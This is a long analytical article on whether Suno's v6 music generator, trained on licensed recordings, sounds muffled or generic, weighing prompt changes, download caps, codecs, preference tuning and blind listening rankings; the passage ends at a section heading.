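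Crosley's tests on the older models show how much a prompt's wording matters. The prompt "rock, energetic" produced generic pop-rock with a radio-friendly male voice, because Suno used its most popular defaults for everything the prompt left open. A prompt with six descriptions, including "room mic drums" and "shouted male vocals", produced recognisable garage rock ten times out of ten. With more than ten descriptions, the songs became muddy and no single quality came through. Crosley settled on four to seven as the best range. If the best range for v6 is different, a prompt that suited v5.5 could now be too vague or too crowded.

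Another difference, according to Digimuziek, is that v5 relied mainly on the style prompt, whereas v6 also follows directions in the lyrics. Old lyrics with bare headings such as "Bridge" therefore give v6 less guidance than it could use. The character limits are the same as in v5.5, so old prompts still fit and nothing alerts users that they need revising.

Relearning also uses credits. Crosley recommends testing whether v6 follows a tag in the lyrics by generating two or three pairs of songs with the tag and as many without it, which takes 40 to 60 credits. A Pro subscriber with ten favourite tags would spend 400 to 600 credits on these tests, or 16 to 24 per cent of a month's allowance.

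This explanation accounts better for complaints that songs are generic than for complaints that they are muffled. Crosley's "muddy" songs were confused in style, which is different from lacking treble. Suno also says v6 understands more of the language musicians use, so one might expect it to handle old prompts at least as well as v5.5 did. The training data may still be involved. A model learns what "garage rock" means from the recordings with that description, so a different collection can change how it responds to the same words.

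### The Variety slider

The Variety slider can rewrite a style prompt before v6 uses it, unless the user sets it to 0. Raising Style Influence to make v6 follow the prompt more closely does not prevent the rewriting, so the song could closely follow a prompt the user did not write.

Suno does not say what Variety's default setting is or what any position other than 0 does. Its advice to "reduce" the slider suggests that the default is above 0. According to Roo Knows, the Japanese reviewer who tried v6 on launch day recommended turning Variety off because the rewritten prompts were shorter and weaker. An older Suno feature, the Prompt Enhancement Helper, instead expanded a two-word idea into a full description and let the user edit it before generating anything.

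If Variety shortens prompts, it could remove the words that keep a song from sounding like an average example of its genre. A subscriber could easily check this by running a disappointing prompt again with the slider at 0. However, the only evidence so far is one reviewer's experience, and no evidence suggests that the setting affects treble. Digimuziek recommends keeping Variety low when testing changes to a prompt, because two songs from the same prompt already differ so much.

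### Custom models and saved voices

Pro and Premier subscribers can each have up to three custom models. When Suno moved these models to v6, their owners could not keep the v5.5 versions.

Adjustments to one model do not normally carry over to another trained from scratch. Suno therefore probably had to adjust v6 again with each subscriber's songs, though it has not explained what it did. The same songs could then produce a different voice or mix because the underlying model was different. Personas, which save the vocal character and style of an earlier song, may have the same problem. Crosley repeats another guide's warning that an unchanged Persona can behave differently after a model change.

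Changes to custom models could explain their owners' complaints, but not those of subscribers who used only the standard models. No one has published songs from the same custom model before and after the move, so how much the custom models changed is unknown.

### Similar complaints about v5 and v5.5

Critics were calling Suno's songs soulless before the company released any licensed model. O'Brien compared v5 with v4.5+ in a 2025 review for The Verge, *Suno's upgraded AI music generator is technically impressive, but still soulless*. He found v5's mixes cleaner and its arrangements more complex, but called the vocals "painfully generic" and said every rock singer ended up sounding like Imagine Dragons or Mumford and Sons.

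O'Brien asked v5 for a solo female voice with no reverb, harmonies or accompaniment. Both songs had reverb and extra singers, and one seemed to have a bass. Henry Phipps, a Suno product manager, was not surprised, and told him the models did not yet understand descriptions of specific effects and recording techniques. O'Brien also tried lyrics close to those of the Rolling Stones' "Gimme Shelter". He got a powerful singer and a full, bluesy band, but none of the emotion he hears when the singer's voice cracks on the original. He objected that v5's music was too polished, without out-of-tune singing or a rough sound even when he asked for them.

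Jack Righteous reported complaints about hiss, clipping, distortion, robotic vocals and flatter emotion in v5.5, but also found users who welcomed the greater control. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Features Explained* credits the model with cleaner separation between instruments and fewer obvious flaws in many songs. Some daily users on Reddit and Discord called v5.5 a step backward. Zinstrel considered it a stopgap meant to appease them while Suno prepared the industry-approved model.

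Some measurements support the complaints about v5.5. *Suno v5 vs v5.5* (Korhonen, 2026), the MasterForge comparison that included the muffled metal track, covers five songs in different genres. For each song, Korhonen generated four versions with each model and analysed the pair that matched most closely. In every song except the metal one, v5.5 had less energy than v5 between 2 and 5 kilohertz, the range that makes voices clear. The drop was 84 per cent for a piano ballad, 67 per cent for indie rock, 54 per cent for hip-hop and 30 per cent for techno, while the metal song gained energy in that range. Korhonen still thought the ballad sounded fuller and clearer in v5.5, with much less background noise.

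Some users were also blaming Suno's deal with Warner before it could have affected the training data of a released model. eesel AI's *Suno review (2026)* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes a Reddit post from 28 May, more than three months before v6 came out. The user complained that after a recent update, both described voices and saved Personas came out as "THE generic voice for that genre", and blamed Warner, wrongly saying it had bought Suno.

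According to Roo Knows, some Reddit users worried during the long wait for v6 that a licensed model would be safer and duller, and a few said they would cancel the day it came out. Roo Knows does not quote the posts. People who expect a dull song may be quicker to find it dull, but these users' prediction could also have been right.

Suno did not train v5 or v5.5 on the licensed data, so its models could sound generic and soulless without that data. The earlier complaints also show that some users will object to almost any new model, so complaints about v6 are, by themselves, weak evidence that quality fell in September.

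v6 may still have made an old fault worse. Suno says the flagship "consistently delivers polished" music, and O'Brien disliked v5's polish. If Suno tuned v6 further toward polish, it could have widened the gap between what most listeners like and what these critics want. The new training data could have added to the problem or had nothing to do with it.

"Muffled" is also a different complaint from hiss or distortion, though the two can be connected, as v5's version of Korhonen's metal song showed. If Suno reduced v5.5's hiss by suppressing the treble, v6 would hiss less but sound more muffled. There are no comparable measurements of v6. The Japanese reviewer could not clearly tell the flagship from v5.5, which suggests that the change was small, but this was one person's impression on the first day.

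### The download caps

Before 3 September, Pro and Premier subscribers could download unlimited songs. Suno set out the new download limits in an FAQ in August. The table compares each plan's limit with the number of songs its credits can produce, and includes Platinum, which Suno introduced in November.

| Plan | Songs the credits can produce | Downloads | Share of songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 a day | 7 in total | – |
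| Pro | 500 a month | 20 a month | 4% |
| Premier | 2,000 a month | 60 a month | 3% |
| Platinum | 3,000 a month | 120 a month | 4% |

Each song counts toward the cap only once, no matter how many times or in how many formats a subscriber downloads it, and its stems (the separate vocal and instrumental tracks) are included. Unused downloads do not carry over to the next month. The caps also apply to songs made before they took effect, so a Pro subscriber with 300 old songs to download would need 15 months to get them all without paying extra.

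If a Pro subscriber makes the full monthly allowance of 500 songs and one in ten is worth keeping, they will want to download 50 but can download only 20. Roo Knows found that extra downloads cost $2.99 each, with no bulk discount, so the other 30 would cost $89.70. In August, the $10 subscription included all 50. Moving to Premier for $30 would be much cheaper, and Roo Knows calculated that it becomes the better deal at 27 downloads a month.

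Suno said the limits would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". In the FAQ, its only suggestion for subscribers who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads was that they could cancel.

The download caps may have made people less forgiving of the sound. A subscriber with unlimited downloads could take a slightly dull song and brighten it in another program. With 20 downloads a month, that song might not seem worth downloading. Many people download far fewer than 20 songs, though, and would never have noticed the limit. Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio can still export without a limit. If they complained about muffled songs as often as Pro subscribers did, the caps would be an unlikely cause, but nobody has compared the two groups.

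### The new terms on ownership

Suno used to describe subscribers' rights more generously. Its *Royalty Free Music* page told anyone who made a song on a paid plan that "you are considered the owner of the song". Its August FAQ instead promised commercial rights to "any song that you download from the platform as a paying subscriber". The terms that took effect on 3 September, which Crosley quotes, forbid commercial use of any song the user has not downloaded "through an approved channel".

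Together with the cap, this means a Pro subscriber can use only 20 more songs commercially each month without buying extra downloads. Streaming a song on Suno or sharing a link to it does not satisfy the condition.

A commenter on Zinstrel concluded that the new terms had shifted ownership against users, and called the result "Ownership on a leash". The commenter had used an AI model to study the terms and asked others to point out mistakes. Another replied that the terms did address ownership but still let Suno use what people uploaded.

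The legal change was narrower than the first reader suggested. According to ConductAtlas, the September terms still assign all of Suno's "right, title and interest" in songs to the Pro and Premier subscribers who make them. Neon Music reported that the earlier terms contained the same assignment and already disclaimed any guarantee that a song would have copyright. The change is that subscribers can no longer sell a song without first using one of a limited number of downloads. Suno may not have updated its wording everywhere, since Crosley's December guide still quotes the older promise of ownership from a help page.

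These terms could explain why a subscriber would be angry at Suno and cancel, but they cannot make a song sound muffled. A subscriber who objected only to the terms would have had little reason to complain about v6 in particular.

### The loss of the older models

The retirement of the older models is more closely connected to the sound. A new model can be better on average but worse at one style. When O'Brien asked for late-1970s krautrock, v4.5+ came close to what he wanted apart from the vocals, while v5 often gave him something closer to 1980s synth-pop. At the time, a krautrock fan could keep using v4.5+, but in September 2026 that fan had to use v6 even if it was worse at krautrock.

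Even if v6 had no more weak spots than v5, it could have caused more complaints because subscribers could no longer avoid those weak spots by choosing another model. They could also compare v6 only with their saved favourites, which would make almost any new model seem worse. But losing the choice made the music they could generate worse only if v6 is worse at something they wanted.

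## Whether licensed training data could make songs sound muffled or generic

Licensing a recording does not change how it sounds. If Suno had trained v6 on the same files as v5.5 but paid for them, the songs would have come out the same. The new training data could have made v6 worse only if it was smaller, less varied or less well recorded than the old data. How much each of these matters depends on how a song generator works.

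Suno has published little about how its models work. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists the architecture of Suno's models from v3 to v6 as undisclosed and their audio output format as undocumented. The fullest account is an undated Sequoia Capital podcast interview with Shulman, titled *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. He gave it before v6 came out, so it describes older models, and v6 may work differently.

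### From a prompt to a song

Before generating music, Suno uses language models to write lyrics if the user has not supplied any, and it expands a phrase such as "'90s hip hop" into more detailed cues about style. The music model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound. Suno gives the model no information about notes or instruments because, according to Shulman, a model given a set of 12 tones could never produce any others.

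Shulman described sound as 48,000 numbers a second, which comes to 8.6 million for one channel of a three-minute song. Predicting them one by one would be very slow, so generators of this kind first use an audio codec to shorten the sequence. Shulman said Suno became possible when the team found a way to compress audio "really, really efficiently". Suno has not published its codec, but Meta has documented the one used in MusicGen, a model trained on licensed music (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*).

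MusicGen's codec divides each second of sound into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. The first code roughly approximates the frame, and each later code approximates the error that remains. A decoder turns the codes back into audio. Since choosing among 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, a second of music takes 50 × 4 × 11 = 2,200 bits. The same second of uncompressed 16-bit mono sound takes 512,000 bits, more than 230 times as many.

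The music model predicts these codes one at a time, a process Sound On Sound compares to predictive text on a phone. Given the prompt and the codes so far, the model estimates how likely each possible next code is, picks one and repeats. Training on real recordings adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the code that actually came next. The training data has its main effect here, because the model learns from it which sounds go with which descriptions and which sounds tend to follow others.

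Engineers call this method autoregression. The main alternative, diffusion, starts with noise and refines a whole excerpt step by step. Shulman said Suno chose autoregression because it wanted complete songs, even though its competitors' clips had crisper sound. "For the longest time, our audio was really not crisp," he said. Many newer systems combine the two methods, using an autoregressive model to plan the song and a diffusion model to fill in the acoustic detail. Suno has not said whether v6 does this.

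Preference tuning follows this training. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of the field, describes how Google's researchers gathered data for an early system by having users listen to pairs of pieces and choose between them on overall quality, musical coherence and fit with the prompt. Shulman said Suno trains its model on its own users' choices through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for songs that score well.

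### Shulman's view of scale

Shulman told Sequoia Capital that music is "really not a scale problem." He argued that developers can raise language models' benchmark scores by making the models larger, but that size helps less in music because there are no right answers to score against. He credited Suno's progress to research and preference data. Suno keeps its models fairly small, which also lets it deliver songs faster.

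The interviewer asked about scaling both computing power and data, but Shulman mostly discussed the size of the models. A small model may still need a wide range of recordings, and he did not say Suno could do without them. His answer therefore gives only limited support to Brody's later claim that research matters more than data.

Other developers' results are mixed. Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen in three sizes on the same music. Listeners rated overall quality at 78.4 out of 100 for the smallest model (300 million parameters), 80.7 for the middle one and 84.8 for the largest (3.3 billion). Size helped in that test, though the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

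Qwen-Music, a 2026 song generator, was trained on more than five million hours of audio, about 13 times the hours listed in Suno's leaked code, although that list was probably incomplete. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, Qwen-Music's developers report that it matched the strongest closed commercial systems in blind tests with experts. The developers evidently thought that so much music was worth collecting, but if the commercial systems were trained on far less, a tie also fits Shulman's view.

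### What could muffle the sound

Digital audio can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, because capturing a tone takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the rise and one for the fall. A generator with a 24 kHz sampling rate therefore produces nothing above 12 kHz, however good its training recordings were.

| Sampling rate | Highest possible frequency | Example |
|---|---|---|
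| 24 kHz | 12 kHz | MusicLM, Google's 2023 model |
| 32 kHz | 16 kHz | MusicGen |
| 44.1 kHz | 22.05 kHz | Stable Audio 3 |
| 48 kHz | 24 kHz | the rate Shulman gave for Suno |

A 48 kHz sampling rate can capture frequencies up to 24 kHz, which is above the range of human hearing. If v6 uses the rate Shulman mentioned, its sampling rate would not explain muffled songs. But the model may still produce little sound near that limit.

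The codec may discard treble well below that limit. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on AI-generated music, reports that EnCodec, the codec family that MusicGen uses, produces 75 frames a second at 24 kHz, with 10 bits per code. Its developers trained versions with different numbers of codes per frame. Each extra code adds 750 bits a second for finer details, and with too few codes, the decoder has to estimate those details. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that decoders working with highly compressed audio lose high frequencies, the precise timing of sound waves and the stereo image. Losing precise timing and stereo could make instruments blur together.

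A codec also learns from recordings, so the new data could have affected v6 through its codec too. Suno has not said whether it trained a new codec when it trained v6 from scratch. If Suno kept the old one, the codec cannot explain a change in September.

Some of this is easy to check with a free spectrum analyser and a few saved songs. If the sound in every v6 song cuts off abruptly at the same frequency and v5.5 songs don't show this, the sampling rate or codec is the likely cause. The muffled v5 metal song that Korhonen measured was instead weak across a broad range of frequencies.

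Faster generation can also dull the sound, and v6 is faster than the models it replaced. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker et al., 2026) describes how this happens in Stability AI's diffusion models. The original model refines each piece over 50 steps. To speed it up, the researchers trained a copy to jump straight to the result. Several results may be plausible, and a model trained to minimise its average error produces something close to their average, which lacks fine detail. The researchers then trained the model against a second network that compared its output with real recordings, which restored much of the detail.

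The medium-sized model was tested at different speeds, always with the same training data, using Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares the statistics of generated music with those of real recordings. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Steps | Time for a two-minute piece | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 3.87 seconds | 0.143 |
| Sped up | 1 | 0.27 seconds | 0.258 |
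| Sped up | 8 | 0.78 seconds | 0.107 |

The one-step version was much worse than the original, so a developer who pushes too far for speed can lose quality without changing the training recordings. But the eight-step version was five times faster than the original and scored closer to real music. The measure is imperfect, since in the MusicGen tests it got worse as the models grew, while listeners' ratings improved.

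These results apply directly only to diffusion models. Developers can speed up an autoregressive model by using fewer codes per second, which leaves less room for detail, or by making the model smaller. Axios describes v6-mini as the more efficient model, so free users may notice a loss of quality that subscribers using the flagship do not.

Training data can muffle songs most directly through poor recordings, because a model trained on dull recordings will reproduce their dullness. To avoid this, developers filter out bad recordings, or label recordings by quality so that they can prompt the model for the better kind. Licensing should have helped Suno, because much of its older training data came from YouTube Music, which streams compressed audio, while a record company can supply studio masters. According to *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a study of preference tuning, earlier developers improved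 their music by further training a finished model on a small, high-quality collection.

The licensed recordings could still have made v6 sound duller if Warner supplied compressed copies or many old recordings with little treble. Suno has not said what kind of files it received. On the available evidence, the codec and the push for speed are more likely than the quality of the licensed recordings to have muffled v6.

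### How a narrower catalogue could make songs generic

The new data is a more plausible cause of generic songs than of muffled ones. If a style accounts for one in every 10,000 hours of recorded music, the 382,000 hours in Suno's leaked code would contain about 38 hours of it, or 650 songs. A collection of 20,000 hours, the size of MusicGen's, would contain 2 hours, or 34 songs. With so few examples, a model would learn from only a handful of singers and arrangements in that style and would probably fill the gaps from a more common one. Warner's selection may be larger or smaller than 20,000 hours, and a given style may be more or less common in it than in music generally.

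A smaller training collection would harm mainstream pop far less than unusual music, because it would still contain thousands of hours of pop. If narrower data is to blame, subscribers who make unusual music should have noticed the biggest decline. Complaints that ordinary pop songs had become generic would point to another cause.

Evans and colleagues found a clear example of this effect in Stable Audio 3. When they asked it for pieces of more than six minutes, the music matched the prompts less well. The medium model's score for matching the prompt fell from 0.390 for two-minute pieces to 0.275. From informal listening, they concluded that the long recordings in the training data were mostly ambient or classical, so the model tended towards those styles when asked for a long piece, whatever else the prompt specified. The training data included plenty of other music, but little of it was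 that long.

This kind of gap can appear wherever two features rarely occur together. A catalogue might have plenty of metal and plenty of female singers but very little metal sung by women. A user who asked v6 for that combination could get a male singer or a softer song, even though the catalogue looks varied when each feature is counted separately.

A large collection does not prevent songs from sounding alike either. Shulman said that Suno, then still using the old training data, was very good at country and pop, and suggested that it did better in more "formulaic" genres. In its weaker genres, users got many bad songs but could find "amazing stuff" if they kept trying.

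*MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated music for sameness. The researchers wrote or sampled 10,000 prompts by each of five methods, including leaving the prompt blank, and ran them through three models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They measured features such as key, tempo, loudness and instruments in the resulting 150,000 instrumental pieces, and compared them with 10,000 recordings by human musicians. The models' music was less varied than the human recordings. Among other differences, it used certain tempos and standard band line-ups too often and lacked silences.

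Of the three models, MusicGen was trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music, while ACE-Step and DiffRhythm were trained on 100,000 and 60,000 hours from undisclosed sources, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. Narrow output is therefore not unique to licensed models. Keating and colleagues also found that switching models changed the music more than switching between methods of writing prompts. If Suno's models behave similarly, an old prompt entered in v6 would have produced different default tempos and instruments regardless of the new model's training data, and rewording the prompt would not have fully restored the old ones.

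### How preference tuning could make songs generic

Preference tuning can remove variety even when the training data stays the same. The usual method gives each possible song x a reward r(x), a score for how much people are expected to like it. It then looks for a new set of probabilities, p′, that raises the average reward without moving too far from the original probabilities, p. In mathematical terms, it maximises

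average reward under p′ − β × KL(p′, p)

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p′ has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. With a large β, the model stays close to what it learned from the recordings. With a small β, it chases the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all possible songs. The quantity above can be rewritten as β·log Z minus β times the divergence between p′ and p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two sets of probabilities are equal, so the best choice is

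p′(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose that for a vague prompt, a model uses a common style of singing 60 per cent of the time and a rare one 40 per cent of the time. The common style has a reward of 1, the rare one 0, and β is 0.5. The common style's weight becomes 0.6 × e² = 4.43, while the rare style's stays at 0.4. The common style's share rises to 4.43/4.83, or about 92 per cent, and the rare style's falls from 40 per cent to about 8 per cent.

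Listeners in this example don't have to dislike the rare style. Developers usually model the chance that a listener prefers one song to another as a logistic function of the difference between the songs' rewards. A difference of 1 then means 73 per cent of listeners prefer the common style and 27 per cent the rare one. After tuning, only 8 per cent of songs are in the style that the 27 per cent prefer.

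A narrower catalogue would add to the effect. The next table shows the rare style's share after tuning if it starts at 40 per cent, and if a change of training data has already cut it to 20 per cent.

| β | Starting at 40% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.5% |

Heavier tuning on the wider catalogue and lighter tuning on the narrower one both lead to 8 per cent, so a subscriber who only hears the songs cannot tell which happened. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but the same problem would arise with any realistic numbers.

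The formula also suggests a rough way to test whether tuning or training data is responsible for a missing style. Tuning multiplies the probabilities that a model already has, so it can make a style rare but cannot add one that the model never learned. If v6-wild, the less closely tuned model, readily produces a style that the flagship rarely produces, the training data probably contained enough of that style, and tuning is the better explanation. If neither model can produce it, the data is the more likely cause. This test assumes that the two models learned from the same recordings, which Suno has not confirmed.

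A detailed prompt reduces the effect, because it limits the choice to songs that fit the description. But tuning can also weaken the prompt's influence. *MusicRL* (2024) describes how Google's researchers tuned their MusicLM model on users' preferences. The music's average score, given by a model trained to predict those preferences, rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5, and listeners also rated the tuned models' music higher than the original's. When the researchers pushed the tuning too far, however, the music matched its prompts much less well, so users of such a model would get pleasant songs that weren't what they had asked for.

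The loss of variety is better documented for images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several ways of tuning image generators on a score that predicts human preferences. Generators tuned with two existing methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, scored very high but lost much of their variety. The paper's own method preserved more of it, so the loss is not inevitable. For music, Modrzejewski and colleagues also warn that preference tuning can reduce diversity. Of the 25 song generators in their table that were first released in 2025 and 2026, 11 are reported to use it.

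Tuning could contribute to a muffled sound if users tend to choose the version with less hiss and that version also has less treble. Suno presumably watches for such effects, but its tests have limits. Shulman said that users might prefer a new model by 10 or 15 per cent in testing, but that this figure did not reliably predict how much they would love it after release.

### Results from other licensed models

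Several developers have trained music models on licensed recordings, and some have published listeners' ratings.

| Model | Training data | Listeners' rating for overall quality | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen (2023) | 20,000 licensed hours | 84.8 out of 100 | MusicLM, 80.5 |
| Stable Audio Open (2024) | 7,300 hours, Creative Commons | 2.95 out of 5, sound effects only | Stable Audio 3 medium, 3.65 |
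| Stable Audio 3 medium (2026) | 806,284 licensed files and 472,618 Creative Commons recordings | 4.20 out of 5 | ACE-Step 1.5, 3.35; DiffRhythm 2, 3.05 |

MusicGen's result is striking because MusicLM had learned from 280,000 hours of recordings, 14 times as much. Most of MusicGen's tracks came from the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5, and its developers acknowledged that the collection leaned towards Western music. They also retrained a rival design, Moûsai, on the same data, and listeners gave it 76.1, which was 8.7 points below the largest MusicGen. Because both models learned from the same recordings, the recordings can't explain the gap. This supports Brody's point that design matters a great deal, although it doesn't show that the data matters little.

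Stable Audio 3 is the best recent evidence that a model trained on licensed music can produce good sound. Evans and colleagues asked 14 people to rate two-minute instrumental pieces for "overall quality", which covered production, realism and the absence of flaws, so a muffled piece should have lost points. They also rated musicality, where Stable Audio 3's medium model scored 4.15, against 3.15 for ACE-Step 1.5 and 2.60 for DiffRhythm 2. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Audio 3* describes the model's training data as fully licensed, and that data includes recordings released under Creative Commons licences.

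The panel was small, and Stability AI was testing its own product. The test used only instrumental prompts, which put the two rivals at a disadvantage because their developers had built them to make songs with vocals. Stable Audio 3 does not make songs with vocals, so its scores do not show whether licensed data produces dull or repetitive singers, which is a large part of what Suno's critics mean by "generic". People who rate pieces one at a time are also unlikely to notice that a model keeps producing similar ones.

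ElevenLabs would be a closer comparison because its music model produces complete songs with vocals. Sacra's *Licensed Catalogs Versus Suno* says the company trained the model on licensed music and launched it with partners including Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. Sacra thinks the model suits customers who care more about clear rights than about the widest range of styles. That is a judgement about the market, and Sacra doesn't report the hours of training data or any listener ratings.

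### Experiments that change only the data

None of the results above comes from training one model on both a wide and a narrow collection. Modrzejewski and colleagues conclude that comparing published systems cannot isolate the effect of training data, because the systems also differ in their codecs, sizes and tests. They describe one study that kept the data fixed and compared autoregression with a relative of diffusion, and neither method was better overall. *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling* (2026) also compares four designs trained on the same 457 hours of Creative Commons music. Because both studies compare designs using the same data, they don't show how changing the data would affect the music.

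An experiment in *Video-Guided Text-to-Music Generation Using Public Domain Movie Collections* (2025) comes closer. Researchers took existing music models and trained them further on public-domain film soundtracks. The variety of the music rose slightly in most cases, but fell noticeably in one model that learned from video as well as text. Perceived quality hardly changed, though listeners' ratings varied too much to reveal small differences. The film music was therefore mostly harmless, but the models had already learned from much larger collections. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch, without that foundation.

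Evans and colleagues found that narrowing the training data helped their smallest model. It made less coherent music when trained on both music and sound effects, so they finished its training on the licensed AudioSparx library alone. The larger models did not have this problem. Shulman describes Suno's models as small, so they may also be sensitive to the mix of training data, and removing podcasts and poor uploads could have improved v6. Stability AI did not test removing whole styles of music, which is a different kind of change.

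## What listening comparisons can show about v6

The critics' case depends on v6 sounding worse than v5.5, but nobody has published a blind comparison of the two. The only published reviewer known to have compared them by ear could not clearly tell them apart. Listeners voting blind rank v6 among the best music models of autumn 2026, but the ranking leaves out every older Suno model. This evidence doesn't settle whether v6 sounds worse than v5.5, about the same or better.

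### Reviews based on listening

Most launch articles that look like reviews report no listening. The closing "Verdict" in Schmahl's article is about the editing tools and the labels, not the sound. DataNorth advised musicians to start by editing a song they had already made, which would show whether v6 can change one line without spoiling the rest, but not whether its new songs sound better. Digimuziek discusses what v6 produces, but compares it with v5 on following directions rather than on sound.

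The Japanese reviewer whose launch-day notes roo summarised apparently knew which model had made each song, and roo does not say how many songs or styles the comparison covered. A modest loss of treble would be easy to miss, and a few songs would not be enough to tell whether v6 keeps using the same singer.

The published description closest to the subscribers' complaints is in *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Its reporter compared v6 with a new rival, ACE Music v1, on three prompts: math rock, K-pop and roots reggae. The reporter found ACE's singing more natural and said v6's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. But v5.5 may have had the same fault. The article is also an admiring profile of ACE, and the reporter does not say whether they knew which model had made each song while listening.

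### Blind votes

The largest listening test of v6 comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from different developers. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test in which evaluators listen to at least 10 seconds of each of two songs, made by different models from the same prompt, and choose one. They see the models' names only after voting. The company makes one track per prompt with each model, so nobody picks the best of several. It also brings the tracks to about the same loudness without changing the balance of treble and bass, so a muffled song still sounds muffled.

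Artificial Analysis turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such scores, called Elo, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its comparisons with the other model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In early November, v6 ranked first among 13 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the ranking for songs with vocals, with 1144 points. v6-mini was second with 1132. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64 per cent of the comparisons between them. Each score had a margin of error of 18 points, so v6 and v6-mini were effectively tied.

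By 15 November, ACE Music v1 had overtaken v6 with 1160 points. Its 16-point lead means listeners would choose its song over v6's about 52 times in 100. 鸿辰's *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, attributes the win partly to luck and reports that v6 still led the instrumental ranking with 1148 points.

These results count against the idea that v6 is badly muffled compared with its competitors. They also suggest that v6-mini loses little by being faster. They are weaker evidence about whether v6 is generic, because each vote involves only one v6 song. The votes also may not reflect what subscribers get from long, carefully tested prompts, since the prompts users submit to Artificial Analysis are limited to 200 characters, while Suno's style field allows 1,000.

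On an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* of 23 September, v5.5 scored 1171, v5 1137 and v4.5 1065, and v6 was not yet listed. The later instrumental score of 1148 for v6 does not show that it is worse than v5.5, because scores are meaningful only relative to other models in the same ranking. The voters also changed. The September ranking used votes from users of Artificial Analysis' website, while the newer ones use only its own private evaluators.

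A somewhat safer method is to compare each Suno model's lead over the same rivals. Seven rivals appear in both the September instrumental ranking and the November vocal ranking.

| Rival | v5.5's lead, instrumental music | v6's lead, songs with vocals |
|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | −6 | 81 |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 69 | 96 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 86 | 93 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 108 | 146 |
| Eleven Music v2 | 121 | 142 |
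| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 136 | 154 |
| Eleven Music | 169 | 145 |

v6 has the larger lead over six of the seven, and its average lead is 122 points, against 98 for v5.5. This is weak evidence that Suno did not fall behind its competitors when it changed models. But Suno may always have been stronger at singing than at instrumental music, in which case v5.5 could have had an even larger lead on songs with vocals.

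### The study of Suno songs from Reddit

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), a study covered in Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*, paired songs that Suno users had made for themselves with songs by independent musicians. The Suno songs came from posts on a Reddit forum for Suno users. Participants heard both songs in a pair and could answer that the first, the second, both or neither came from AI, or that they could not tell.

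Each participant judged two random pairs and two pairs of similar songs. A fifth pair tested attention by pairing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song whose first line said that it was not human. Of the 653 people who started, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before, which left 1,232 answers.

| Pairs | Correct, when the listener named one song as AI |
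|---|---|
| Random | 53% |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, songs with lyrics only | 75% |
| All | 60% |

The result for random pairs did not differ significantly from guessing. The percentages leave out the 43 per cent of answers in which people chose "both", "neither" or "cannot tell", which were always wrong or undecided. With those answers included, participants were right 34 per cent of the time.

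The study cannot show whether v6 is worse than v5.5. Its songs came from Reddit posts made no later than February 2025, before Suno released v4.5, so none came from v5, v5.5 or v6. The researchers downloaded about 12,000 songs, but participants heard at most 15 of them in the main test. Reddit users chose which songs to post, presumably ones they liked.

Listeners were also asked a different question, which was whether the music sounded human. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that such tests conflate sounding human with being good. A muffled v6 song might pass for an old recording and still disappoint the subscriber who made it.

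Listeners in the study were better at spotting AI songs when the songs they compared were similar, so tests of v6 should reveal more by comparing songs from the same prompt than by comparing unrelated ones. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were also better at it, as were those who already knew about AI music. Experienced subscribers may therefore hear faults that a general audience misses.

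"Generic" was already among the most common labels the researchers gave to participants' comments, along with "artificial" and "robotic". Some of those comments were about the human songs.

### Spectrum measurements

No published measurements compare the frequencies in v6 songs with those in v5.5 songs. Korhonen's measurements of v5 and v5.5 for MasterForge show how easily such a comparison could mislead. Korhonen measured shimmer, the metallic flutter in high sounds, as the share of a song's energy between 6 and 14 kilohertz. From v5 to v5.5, that share fell by 55 and 13 per cent in two of the five songs and rose by 16, 64 and 258 per cent in the other three. By this measure v5.5 was worse on most of the songs, a conclusion MasterForge rejects. The largest rise was in the metal song, whose treble v5 had muffled.

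A useful measurement of v6 would average many songs made from the same prompts, since two individual songs may differ simply because one has a busier drummer. The files would also need to be in the same format, because an MP3 can lose treble that an uncompressed file keeps. Even then, the measurement could confirm a loss of treble but not whether listeners mind it.

### Why informal comparisons mislead

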